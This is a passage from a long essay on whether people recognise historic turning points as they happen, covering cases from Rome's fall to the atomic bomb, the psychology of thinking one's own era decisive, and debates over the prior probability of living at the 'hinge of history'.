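Their evidence on forecasting is more directly relevant, since calling an event historic is a forecast. They cite tournaments from the 1980s and 1990s in which experts made nearly 30,000 predictions about world affairs. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. More recently, social scientists predicted how trends such as depression and political polarisation would change during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and did no better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

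### Turning points that people recognised quickly

On 31 May 1945, more than nine weeks before the destruction of Hiroshima, the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a committee of officials and scientists that the atomic bomb meant "a new relationship of man to the universe". The public recognized the bomb's importance almost as soon as it heard the news. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer collected American reactions from the first hours and days. On the evening of 6 August, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn warned his listeners that someone would eventually be able to use an improved version of the weapon against them. Within two weeks, the editor Norman Cousins published the essay "Modern Man Is Obsolete".

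Physicists had been slower to recognise the discovery that made the bomb possible. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Like Darwin in Wales, Fermi had the evidence but no concept that explained it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anybody followed this up. The correct explanation came only around the end of 1938, after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, several physicists saw that a bomb might be possible.

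The French Revolution also impressed people almost immediately. On 30 July 1789, sixteen days after a crowd stormed the Bastille, the British politician Charles James Fox wrote to a friend that it was by far the greatest event that had ever happened in the world. The historian William Sewell, in a 1996 article on the Bastille, describes how deputies in the National Assembly came to treat the crowd's violence as a legitimate act by a sovereign people, and so gave the word "revolution" its modern meaning. Risi and colleagues use his work to show how much an ideal chronicler would have had to foresee in July 1789, including a lasting change in ideas of sovereignty. But they add that within days people saw the attack as a legitimate act of popular revolution, which might already have seemed historic. Louis XVI's diary entry for 14 July, "nothing", is a popular counterexample, but the diary was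 largely a record of his hunting, and he had not caught anything that day.

On 20 September 1792, during the French Revolution, French artillery turned back an invading Prussian army at Valmy, with only a few hundred casualties on each side. The German poet Goethe, who was travelling with the invaders, recalled telling some dispirited officers that evening that a new epoch in world history had begun there, and that they could say they had been present. This famous remark is less reliable than it seems, because he published the story in 1822, when everyone knew about the French Republic and Napoleon.

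Goethe probably did not invent the whole story. A week after the battle of Valmy, he wrote to his friend Karl Ludwig von Knebel that he was glad to have seen it all with his own eyes, and to be able to say that he had played a very small part in "this important epoch". The letter shows that he already thought the times were important, but not that he singled out Valmy as the beginning of a new age. The deputies in Paris abolished the monarchy the day after the battle, before they could have had much idea of what the battle would mean.

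### The Americas

Printers in several cities issued Columbus's letter about his first voyage within months, so news of it travelled fast. According to *The Prolonged Discovery of America*, however, nobody perceived the impact of what had begun in 1492, least of all Columbus. On his third voyage, in 1498, he wrote of seeing "another world" at the mouth of the Orinoco, but on his fourth he was again looking for a way through what he took to be the edge of Asia.

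Others saw more in the discovery. By 1507 the German mapmaker Martin Waldseemüller had drawn the new lands as a separate continent and called them America. *New Worlds Ancient Texts* relates that in 1517 the Dutch scholar Erasmus asked what else the ancient geographers had got wrong if they were mistaken that there were only three continents. *New World Encounters* (2023) quotes the Spanish priest Francisco López de Gómara, who in 1552, sixty years after the first landing, called the discovery the greatest event since the creation of the world, apart from the birth and death of Christ. Gómara also had reason to exaggerate. The John Carter Brown Library's *La istoria de las Indias. y Conquista de Mexico* points out that he had close ties to Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, and wrote his book as a heroic tale that ends with Cortés's achievements.

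Historians disagree about whether Gómara was typical. J. H. Elliott argued in *The Old World and the New* (1970) that for about a century the discovery of the Americas affected European thought much less than people later assumed. Arthur Slavin replied that the discovery had an "immediate and revolutionary impact" on political ideas. His evidence includes Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), whose starting point was Amerigo Vespucci's letters about the New World. A 1976 review of the dispute in The New York Review of Books concluded that neither side could prove its case, because nobody can document small shifts in thinking across so many fields and add them up.

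Elliott and Slavin could both be right if educated Europeans quickly wrote about America but fitted it into what they already believed. A later review in The New York Review of Books describes the historian Anthony Grafton's account in roughly this way. Scholars gave the new lands a noble name, a biblical pedigree and a place in their existing geographies, which removed much of the shock. For the people already living in the Americas, the arrival of the Spanish was a catastrophe within a generation, and they recognized it as one.

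### The Industrial Revolution

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called the discovery of America and of the sea route to India round the Cape of Good Hope "the two greatest and most important events recorded in the history of mankind". He added that even after nearly three centuries nobody could have seen all their consequences. That year, James Watt's steam engines began working commercially in Britain. Smith described the division of labour in a pin factory in detail but gave no hint that an industrial revolution was starting.

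The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo not only overlooked the Industrial Revolution but had a theory of growth that practically ruled it out. In their time nearly all food, fibre, timber and animal power came from the land. Since the supply of good land was fixed, they reasoned, a growing population would have to farm poorer soil, each extra worker would add less output than the one before, and growth would eventually stop in what they called the stationary state. Their theory fit every earlier economy, but it was ceasing to fit their own because coal provided energy that did not have to be grown.

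People who failed to notice the Industrial Revolution had some excuse, because Britain's income per head at first grew too slowly to notice without modern statistics. Even those who saw that something had changed could fail to understand what it was. John Stuart Mill called his time an age of transition in 1831, but in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he still expected economic growth to end in a stationary state, and doubted that all the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily work.

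People closer to the factories noticed the change sooner. In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a former Glasgow merchant, wrote that nobody could look at the previous thirty years of British manufacturing without "wonder and astonishment". A year later the mill owner Robert Owen warned that the spread of factories was forming a new character in the population. By the 1830s French writers were comparing the change to their own political revolution. But "Industrial Revolution" became the standard English name only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, about a century after the process began.

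### The end of the western Roman Empire

Textbooks date the end of the western empire to 476, when Odoacer, a general of barbarian troops in Italy, deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus. Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, found no contemporary in the west who commented on the significance of the deposition. The earliest definite surviving statement that it ended the western empire is in a chronicle that Marcellinus, an official, wrote in Constantinople in about 518. He may have been repeating a view that the historian Eustathius had recorded up to fifteen years earlier, which would put the delay between 27 and 42 years.

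Croke explains why people in Italy did not see Odoacer's removal of Romulus Augustulus in 476 as final. The western throne had been empty several times since 455, once for about a year and a half, so this could easily have been another gap. Julius Nepos, who had fled to Dalmatia the year before, was also still the lawful western emperor, and Odoacer minted coins in his name until Nepos died in 480. The Senate kept its privileges under Odoacer and gained influence. It became clear that there would be no new western emperor only as the years passed without one.

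The lack of comment on 476 in the sources is weak evidence of what people thought at the time, because few people were writing histories. Fröhlich (2025), in *The Historiographical Crisis of the Fifth Century*, shows that Latin writers produced many short chronicles between about 420 and 460, but that this activity broke off abruptly in the 450s and revived only around 500.

Some people in the east did notice a decline. The writer Malchus remarked on the sorry state of the Romans in the late 470s, and opponents of the Church council of Chalcedon spoke of the end of the Roman Empire in the same decade. They were not talking about Romulus in particular. Marcellinus gave a second date for the fall of the west, 454, when the emperor Valentinian III murdered Aetius, the last general strong enough to hold off the barbarians.

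Contemporaries may not have missed a turning point in 476, since historians have found it hard to say what changed that year. The classicist Niccolai writes in *Why Did Rome Fall?* that anyone in Constantinople who announced the end of the Roman Empire that year would have been ridiculed. The eastern half lasted until 1453. By contrast, when the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, Jerome wrote from Bethlehem that the city that had taken the whole world had itself been taken. The sack shocked the Mediterranean world, but the western empire lasted more than sixty years after it.

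### The Linnean Society in 1858

On 1 July 1858 members of the Linnean Society of London, a club of naturalists, heard a joint paper by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace that set out the theory of evolution by natural selection. The following May, six months before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the society's president, Thomas Bell, regretted that the past year had not produced any of the striking discoveries that "at once revolutionize" a science.

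People have mocked Bell ever since, though he had more excuse than the story suggests. Neither Darwin nor Wallace attended the meeting, because Wallace was in the Malay Archipelago and Darwin's baby son had just died. Janet Browne's biography *Charles Darwin: The Power of Place* (2002) describes a long meeting with several other papers, at which nobody discussed this one. The paper was a sketch with little of the evidence later presented in the *Origin*. Bell was also strictly correct that no discovery that year had revolutionized science "at once".

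Readers of Darwin and Wallace's 1858 paper on natural selection judged it very differently. The ornithologist Alfred Newton later recalled that he read it that summer and immediately saw that it solved problems he had been struggling with. Samuel Haughton, a Dublin geologist, decided, in Darwin's summary, that everything new in it was false and everything true in it was old. The *Origin*, published about 17 months after the paper was presented, made evolution a public controversy within weeks.

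### Does it matter whether the change is sudden?

The delays vary enormously:

| Turning point | Early recognition of its importance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, August 1945 | Stimson in May 1945, broadcasters on the day | None |
| Storming of the Bastille, July 1789 | Fox's letter of 30 July | 16 days |
| Natural selection, July 1858 | Reaction to the *Origin*, from November 1859 | About 17 months |
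| End of the western empire, 476 | Eustathius or Marcellinus, about 503 to 518 | 27 to 42 years |
| Industrial Revolution, from about 1770 | Colquhoun, 1814 | About 45 years |
| Columbus's landing, 1492 | Erasmus in 1517, Gómara in 1552 | 25 to 60 years |

The idea that people recognise sudden, visible events and miss slow processes fits some turning points but not others. It fits the bomb and the Bastille, which were sudden, and the Industrial Revolution, which was slow. But Odoacer deposed Romulus in a matter of days, and Rome's decline over generations was easier to see. Almost a century before 476, the Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus had written that Rome was passing into old age. Other sudden events also drew little notice. The Linnean Society heard the theory of natural selection in a single evening, and when Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor to reporters in 1948, the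 *New York Times* gave it a few paragraphs in a column of radio news.

Large effects that ordinary people can see straight away seem to matter more. The atomic bomb destroyed a city in one morning. The Bastille held only seven prisoners, but its fall forced the king to withdraw his troops from Paris within days. By contrast, Italians paid the same taxes to the same officials the morning after Romulus was deposed, and a transistor looked like a small metal cylinder with wires. To recognize a turning point, people also need a concept that fits it. Europeans in 1492 had maps that showed three continents, and economists in 1776 had a theory in which a shortage of land always ended growth.

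Six cases cannot settle this, and they were chosen with hindsight. Each is in the table because it turned out to matter, so the table can show how often people missed real turning points but not how often they raised false alarms. It also tends to make contemporaries look more perceptive than they were, because it counts the first person known to have got it right, and among thousands of writers somebody will nearly always call an event historic. When the crew of Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in 1969, President Nixon called it the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation. Gómara had used almost the same words about America, with much more reason, but a listener could not have told from the wording which of them to believe.

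### How much a contemporary's impression is worth

Suppose thoughtful people sense that they are living through history in half of all real turning points and a quarter of ordinary periods. Their impression then has a Bayes factor of two, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%. Both rates are guesses, but the evidence is weak mainly because people have this impression in so many ordinary periods. The diplomats of 1979 flagged only one in ten of the cables that historians later chose, well below the half supposed here, but their flag was still about twenty times as informative because they attached it to so few ordinary cables.

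So a claim that something is historic deserves more attention from a person who rarely makes such claims than from one who makes them every year. A general lack of excitement is also poor evidence that nothing important is happening, since most Britons in 1780 and most Romans in 476 would have reported nothing unusual. Some contemporaries based their judgment on more than an impression. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard thought nuclear fission could lead to a bomb because he suspected that each split uranium atom released more than one neutron, enough to keep a chain reaction going. That March he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons in an experiment at Columbia University and found them.

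## Why is the belief attractive?

Psychologists have found several habits of mind that might make people feel their own time is decisive, whatever is happening in the world. But most of their studies concern a person's own life, country or neighbours, so they are only indirect evidence of why people believe their era will decide the future.

### Present events feel bigger

MacAskill blamed Li Si's speech on salience bias. Leaf Van Boven, Katherine White and Michaela Huber tested something close to this in *Immediacy Bias in Emotion Perception* (2009). In five experiments, people looked at upsetting pictures, watched emotional films or read about terrorist threats, and tended to judge their latest reaction as stronger than the one before, whether the gap was two seconds or twenty minutes. Reminding them that memories of emotion fade reduced the bias.

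The vividness of present events helps to explain why a crisis in this morning's news feels more important than the Cuban missile crisis. It could also make the present seem more important than the future, whose events haven't happened yet. But vividness alone doesn't explain the belief, because the present is always vivid and the belief comes and goes, as it did among the American voters Gallup polled. Vivid events also don't always seem decisive to the people living through them, as Marcus Aurelius's view of the plague and war of his time shows.

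### The end-of-history illusion

A better-known finding, from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), seems to fit more closely. The study surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a French television show's website. People of every age said they had changed a lot in the past ten years but expected to change much less in the next ten.

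In the main study, 7,519 adults took a short personality test. The psychologists then randomly assigned them to answer it again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared the changes that 28-year-olds predicted, for example, with the changes that 38-year-olds remembered, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. The predicted changes were smaller than the remembered ones. The team found the same pattern when it asked 2,717 people about their values, and 7,130 about preferences such as their favourite food and their best friend. In a last study of 170 people, some said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 on average for a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

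Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that nobody had followed these people for ten years to measure how much they really changed, so the older ones may have exaggerated their past changes. The team had tried to rule this out with data on 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, their two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, close to the French survey's figure for remembered change (0.51) and further from its figure for predicted change (0.65). The comparison is rough, though, because the Americans answered a different questionnaire. Jarrett also thought the concert study was unfair, since people know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums.

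The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic problem, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Suppose each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing in the next decade. Your best guess for each is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 83%. Somebody who answers "the same" five times has made no mistake. The team had a partial answer. It had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and these people still expected less change than they remembered.

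In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) analyzed surveys of 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. In the second survey, participants also predicted their rating ten years ahead. About 36% expected too little change, 38% were right and 26% expected too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people do not have the illusion about their life satisfaction.

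In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, the original team of Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that one should measure how much each person's life satisfaction changes, in either direction, because the average can stay steady while individuals change, just as the average height of a skyscraper's elevators hardly varies although each one keeps moving. Busseri and Harris (2020) ran that analysis in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* and agreed that people's satisfaction had changed more than they predicted, by 0.97 points on average rather than 0.82. But they replied that the direction of change also matters. People in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline.

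Both sides calculated correctly, but a gap of 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale is weak evidence of an illusion. Ellenberg's argument applies here too, since a person who can't tell whether life will get better or worse should predict little change, even if some change is certain. Some of the 0.97 is probably also noise, because the same person may answer 7 one day and 8 the next.

The evidence about personality is stronger. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought the five main personality traits changed less than nearly all the others. Yet in long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. Respondents were judging people in general,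 so their answers don't depend on memories of their own pasts.

Bellemare, in *Chronocentrism and the "End of History" Illusion* (2013), took the original finding as strong evidence for chronocentrism. Seavey, in the Quillette essay *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis* (2026), also extends the finding from individual lives to eras. He suggests that people divide continuous experience into events with beginnings and ends, and so find it hard to leave the future open.

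The trouble with this step is that people under the illusion think the big changes are over. Someone who thought this about history would agree with Fukuyama, who expected boredom, and not with Li Si, who thought everything was still undecided. The illusion could still support part of the hinge of history hypothesis, because anyone who says no later time will matter as much must expect the future to be fairly settled. Quoidbach and his colleagues suggest that people may think a change is unlikely because they find it hard to imagine. Someone who made that mistake about the twenty-fifth century could easily believe that no century after the twenty-first will matter as much.

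Researchers don't know whether people think this way about history. Jarrett asked in 2013 whether the illusion extends to human culture, and Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, were still asking whether people believe the human species has changed more in the past than it will in the future. Researchers could find out with two survey questions, one about the last fifty years and one about the next fifty.

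The illusion also varies between countries. Haas and Omura found it in both the United States and Japan, but the gap between past and future change in life satisfaction was about twice as large among Americans (0.34 points against 0.16). In the four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, while Chinese participants expected to change about as much. If this illusion were the main source of the belief that one's era is decisive, the belief should be rare in China. Li Si, the Yellow Turbans and Li Hongzhang suggest that it isn't, although three examples from two thousand years are weak evidence.

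### One's own lifetime as the measure

In a 1985 survey by Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, interviewers asked 1,410 American adults to name one or two especially important national or world events or changes from the previous fifty years. Respondents named the Second World War most often, followed by the Vietnam War. Schuman and Scott reported in *Generations and Collective Memories* (1989) that people tended to name events from their own teens and early twenties. Researchers later found similar patterns in Britain, Germany and Japan, though not for every event.

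A big enough event can override this tendency. When the Pew Research Center asked 2,025 Americans in 2016 which events in their lifetime had affected the country most, 76% mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Every generation mentioned the attacks most often, including people who were in their fifties or older when they happened.

The habit of giving special importance to the years of one's youth explains why people overrate some part of their own lifetime, but it favours the present only among the young. It would make the present seem decisive to a student of twenty, while a woman of seventy should think that the great events happened half a century ago.

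People also think that morals began to decline during their own lifetime. For *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that about 220,000 Americans had answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that people were behaving worse than before. But when pollsters asked people about the present, for example whether they had been treated with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. In another of their studies, people thought that morals had been steady until about when they were born, and had declined since.

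Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in moral decline by combining two known biases. People hear mostly about other people's bad behaviour, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. Neither bias would make people see a decline before their own birth, since they have no memories of that time.

If people's standards fell along with their behaviour, they would still report that others treated them respectfully, so steady answers don't prove that morals haven't declined. But cooperation between American strangers in laboratory games rose slightly between 1956 and 2017, which is difficult to reconcile with a general collapse.

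The illusion of moral decline explains the belief that things are getting worse, which is different from the belief that the present is decisive. Hesiod held the first belief without the second. A steady decline has no turning point unless people also believe it is about to become irreversible.

### A story with an ending

The British critic Frank Kermode, in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), pointed out that a clock makes the same sound over and over, but people hear "tick" and then "tock", a beginning and an end. He thought that people treat history the same way. They are born and die in the middle of the story, so they imagine a beginning and an end that give their own moment meaning. A place just before the end, or on the border between two ages, is much more satisfying than one somewhere in the middle.

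This account fits the belief better than the laboratory findings do. It also explains how believers treat failed predictions. Miller's followers could change the date because they needed the ending more than any particular day. Kermode wrote when many people thought the threat of nuclear war made their position unique. He doubted it, because people in earlier crises had felt the same way, on evidence that looked just as good to them.

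His evidence comes from literature and theology, and nearly all of it from cultures shaped by the Bible, which starts with the creation of the world and finishes with its end. People who think history is cyclical should feel the need much less. The 2026 survey of Americans' end-of-world beliefs could not test this, because its sample included nobody from religions that teach that view.

Kermode's theory doesn't explain why people would want the turning point to come before they die rather than just after. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg offered a reason in *Lebenszeit und Weltzeit* ("Lifetime and World Time", 1986). He described a growing mismatch between the length of a life and the length of the world's history. Astronomers and geologists had shown that the past was far longer than people had thought, and science had become a task that no generation would finish. The world had existed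 for ages before any given person was born and would carry on unchanged after they died. Blumenberg interpreted the expectation of an imminent end as a wish to make the two lengths match, because a person who lives through the climax of history misses nothing. His most extreme example is Hitler, who would not leave his plans to any successor and, when they failed, wanted Germany to be destroyed with him.

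Of all these accounts, Blumenberg's gives the clearest motive for believing that one's own lifetime is the decisive one. It also suggests a way to tell whether the wish to be present for history's climax influences the belief. Parfit's claim about the next few centuries would do little to satisfy that wish, while the claim that people alive now are among the most influential ever would satisfy it completely. If people who start with Parfit's claim tend to move to the bolder one without new evidence, the wish is a likely reason. Blumenberg collected no data on whether this happens.

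### Self-importance

Standage defines chronocentrism as an "egotism", which suggests a simpler cause. People think highly of themselves, and perhaps also of everything that is theirs, including their century. The best figures on this sort of inflation are about places. In *Collective Narcissism*, Putnam, Ross and colleagues (2018) asked 2,898 Americans what percentage of US history their home state had contributed. The state averages ranged from 9% in Iowa to 41% in Virginia, and all fifty added up to 907%.

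In *We Made History* (2018), Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries a similar question about their country's contribution to world history. The average answer was 11% in Switzerland, 30% in the United States and 61% in Russia. The averages for all 35 countries, fewer than a fifth of the world's total, added up to 1,156%.

Vanity is only one possible reason for such answers. Gahner, in *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, connects the national figures with how people estimate proportions in general. People often greatly overestimate small shares, even when they have no stake in the answer. The American results point to both causes, since people who lived elsewhere also overestimated a state's share, but by much less than its residents did. Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues (2024), in *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism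 and numeracy*, studied residents of 12 states and found that inflated claims were related both to an exaggerated regard for one's group and to skill with numbers.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, has described experiments in which people overestimated the contribution of even made-up territories, so national pride cannot fully explain the effect. People seem to have favoured whichever region they knew most about. They overestimated less when the researchers listed the other regions separately rather than as a group.

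The same thing could easily happen with centuries. A person who compares the twenty-first century with "the rest of history" knows the first in detail and the second only vaguely, and listing the other centuries one by one might lower their estimate of the twenty-first century's importance. Pride in one's group needn't favour the present, though, since a Virginian who credits the state with 41% of American history is probably thinking of Washington and Jefferson.

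To show that self-importance leads people to the belief, researchers would have to measure both in the same people, and no published study seems to have done so. Haas and Omura came fairly close when they gave 1,609 Americans and Japanese a self-esteem questionnaire and asked how their personalities had changed and would change. Americans with higher self-esteem showed a larger end-of-history illusion, but in Japan the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. But they asked about people's own lives, not their era, and self-esteem is not the same as thinking oneself unusually important. In *Concept Creep of Collective Narcissism*, Chopik, Holtzman and colleagues measured inflated views of a home state in a pre-registered study of 539 students, and objected to the loose use of "narcissism" for such views.

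To test properly whether self-importance causes the belief, researchers would need to give people a standard narcissism questionnaire and ask separately about each of the four claims that "turning point" can cover. If it does, narcissism scores should correlate most strongly with agreement that people alive now have unusual influence, and hardly at all with agreement that change is fast. The researchers would also need to check how good each person is with percentages, and to ask about another period, such as the sixteenth century, to identify people who rate everything as important. About 800 people would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1.

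Everyone in such a survey would be judging the same period, so differences in their answers could not come from the period itself, but they could come from what each person knew about it. A correlation between feeling important and believing that this century is decisive would not show which causes the other, since someone who came to the belief for good reasons might feel more important as a result. Surveying the same people again a few years later would help show which came first.

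## How unlikely is the claim before any evidence is weighed?

The belief that one's own era is decisive could be true whatever draws people to it, so its prior probability matters. Philosophers have estimated that probability at anywhere from about 5% to one in a million trillion.

### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in your reference class. If n people ever live, and you know nothing about your place among them, your probability of being one of the m most influential is m/n. Similarly, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

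He then argues that the future population could be vast. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and at a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people would live in that time. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, about a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people ever is then a million divided by a trillion trillion, or one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of drawing a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the prior is one in a hundred million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

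Even the weaker claim about the next thousand years has a low prior probability. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior chance that a given person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

A low prior doesn't always discredit a belief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who see one rightly believe what they see. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like finding the pack in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards. Anyone who saw that would suspect that nobody had shuffled the cards. Likewise, people who conclude that they are among the most influential who will ever live should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome a prior this small, so much depends on whether the prior is right.

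### If humanity may not last

Mogensen, who objected that survival is in doubt at Parfit's hinge, shows that allowing for this doubt changes the prior enormously. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew N, the prior of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over every possible value, weighted by its probability:

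prior = E(1/N) = sum over all n of (1/n) × Pr(N = n)

The prior is the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of centuries civilisation lasts. This differs from 1 divided by the expected value of N. MacAskill used something like the second calculation in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes the expected number of centuries at least a million, so he set the prior for this century at one in a million. He then raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that time. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that he should have set the prior at 1/n conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries.

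A constant extinction risk of 1% a century shows the difference. The expected number of centuries, including this one, is 100, which suggests a prior of 1% that this is the most influential century left. But there is a 1% chance that this is the last century, in which case it is certainly the most influential one left. There is a 0.99% chance that exactly two centuries remain, so that this one has a 1 in 2 chance, and a 0.98% chance that three remain. Continuing in this way gives

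1% × 1 + 0.99% × 1/2 + 0.98% × 1/3 + … = about 4.65%

The prior cannot be lower than the chance that this century is the last. Mogensen credits a similar point to William Kiely, a commenter on MacAskill's post.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the current generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, each member has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people left. Multiplying by 10% gives 1 in 77,000, and the possibility of a longer future raises the chance slightly. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

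MacAskill could reply by counting the dead too. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people in history is at most 1 in 100,000, however soon humanity dies out. Mogensen answers that nobody can pass money back to the dead, so comparing ourselves with them doesn't help an altruist decide when to spend it. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, since he argues elsewhere that influence has grown over time.

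### If humanity does last

Mogensen's calculation gives much less support to the conditional claim that, if humanity survives, we are among the most influential people ever. In the example with a 1% risk, about three fifths of the 4.65% comes from futures that last ten centuries or less, in which this century is one of only a few candidates. Humanity has a 37% chance of lasting more than a hundred centuries, but if it does, the probability that this century is the most influential is only about 0.6%. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the prior is back at one in a million trillion.

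People who believe in Parfit's hinge need the conditional claim. Suppose a woman thinks that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next few centuries, and that if it does, its descendants will fill the galaxy but none will be as influential as we are. She must then think there is about a 50% chance that we are among the most influential people in an enormous history. In his correction, MacAskill directed his argument at this combined claim.

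He also defended the choice by saying that only long futures matter to somebody who cares about the distant future. But the length of the future may depend on what people do now. If we could have prevented our own extinction and failed to, the future would be short, but our failure would have mattered enormously. It would have mattered that much only because a vast number of people would otherwise have followed us, and to call our own time the hinge, we would have to believe we were more influential than nearly all of them. Mogensen therefore refutes MacAskill's figure for Parfit's version of the claim but does not make the conditional claim any more likely.

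### A prior weighted towards early times

Toby Ord thinks the uniform prior is wrong. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that when a range of times has no known end, the probability should fall for later times instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. Some pivotal events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, also prevent later ones.

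If the chance of a turning point were known and the same in every century, the probability that the first one happens in a given century would fall exponentially over time. Nobody knows the chance, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the event hasn't happened in n periods, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a version that starts by favouring chances near 0 or 1, which gives about half that probability.

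He then measures history in lives instead of centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history. This raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% in the version he prefers. The essayist Freddie deBoer uses calendar time, which makes any one lifetime look negligible.

MacAskill replied that Ord was answering a different question. A lock-in might happen this century without anyone now alive being able to affect it, in which case we would not be especially influential. He also thought the rule failed for superlatives in general. Under it, the first human would be 50% confident that she was the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also don't add up to 1. If exactly three people ever live, one of them has to be the most influential, but the rule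 gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4.

The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from, say, the Industrial Revolution or the first mammals. Finally, MacAskill worried, though less firmly, that the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, a lock-in of fascist values and a lock-in of any kind.

Ord answered most of this. He would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, or where the total population is radically uncertain, so he wouldn't apply it to the strongest person in a population of known size. The starting date makes little difference if one counts lives, because few people lived in the earliest times. More specific events need lower starting probabilities. But his 5% is still the probability of a pivotal event, which could be extinction, not the probability that we are the most influential people in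 a long history.

The past also counts against Ord's prior, as he conceded. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event was only 1 in 2,001. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should make us think these events are very rare. The problem is much smaller if the past is measured in lives instead of centuries, because it then amounts to twenty periods, and the chance of getting through them was 1 in 21.

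Another commenter objected that Ord's prior still makes great influence over a long future very unlikely. Ord's rule is close to one that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed, which gives an x% chance that we are among the first x% of all people. With about 100 billion people born so far, the chance that a trillion trillion will ever live is about one in ten trillion. Ord replied that the size of such futures makes up for their improbability. A future ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so every order of magnitude adds the same expected number of people and the total is infinite. He admitted that this result may be fragile, because an upper limit on the population would remove it.

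MacAskill agreed that early generations deserve extra weight, though less than Ord gives them. After allowing for how early we seem to be and how fast the economy is growing, he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". Gregory Lewis, another commenter, later found the range suspiciously narrow. The two priors in MacAskill's paper differ by a factor of ten billion, but his final range spans only a factor of ten, and it is hard to see where the extra precision came from.

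### Is it stranger to be influential or to be early?

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that most of the improbability MacAskill sees in our being so influential comes from our being so early. It would be astonishing for a random member of a population of a trillion trillion to be among the first 100 billion. If about a tenth of those 100 billion people are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as living this early. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are early.

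Before looking at our own position, Shlegeris also finds it plausible that early people would be unusually influential. Like Parfit, he points out that people are easier to wipe out before they spread through space. They may also invent the means to destroy themselves before the means to protect themselves.

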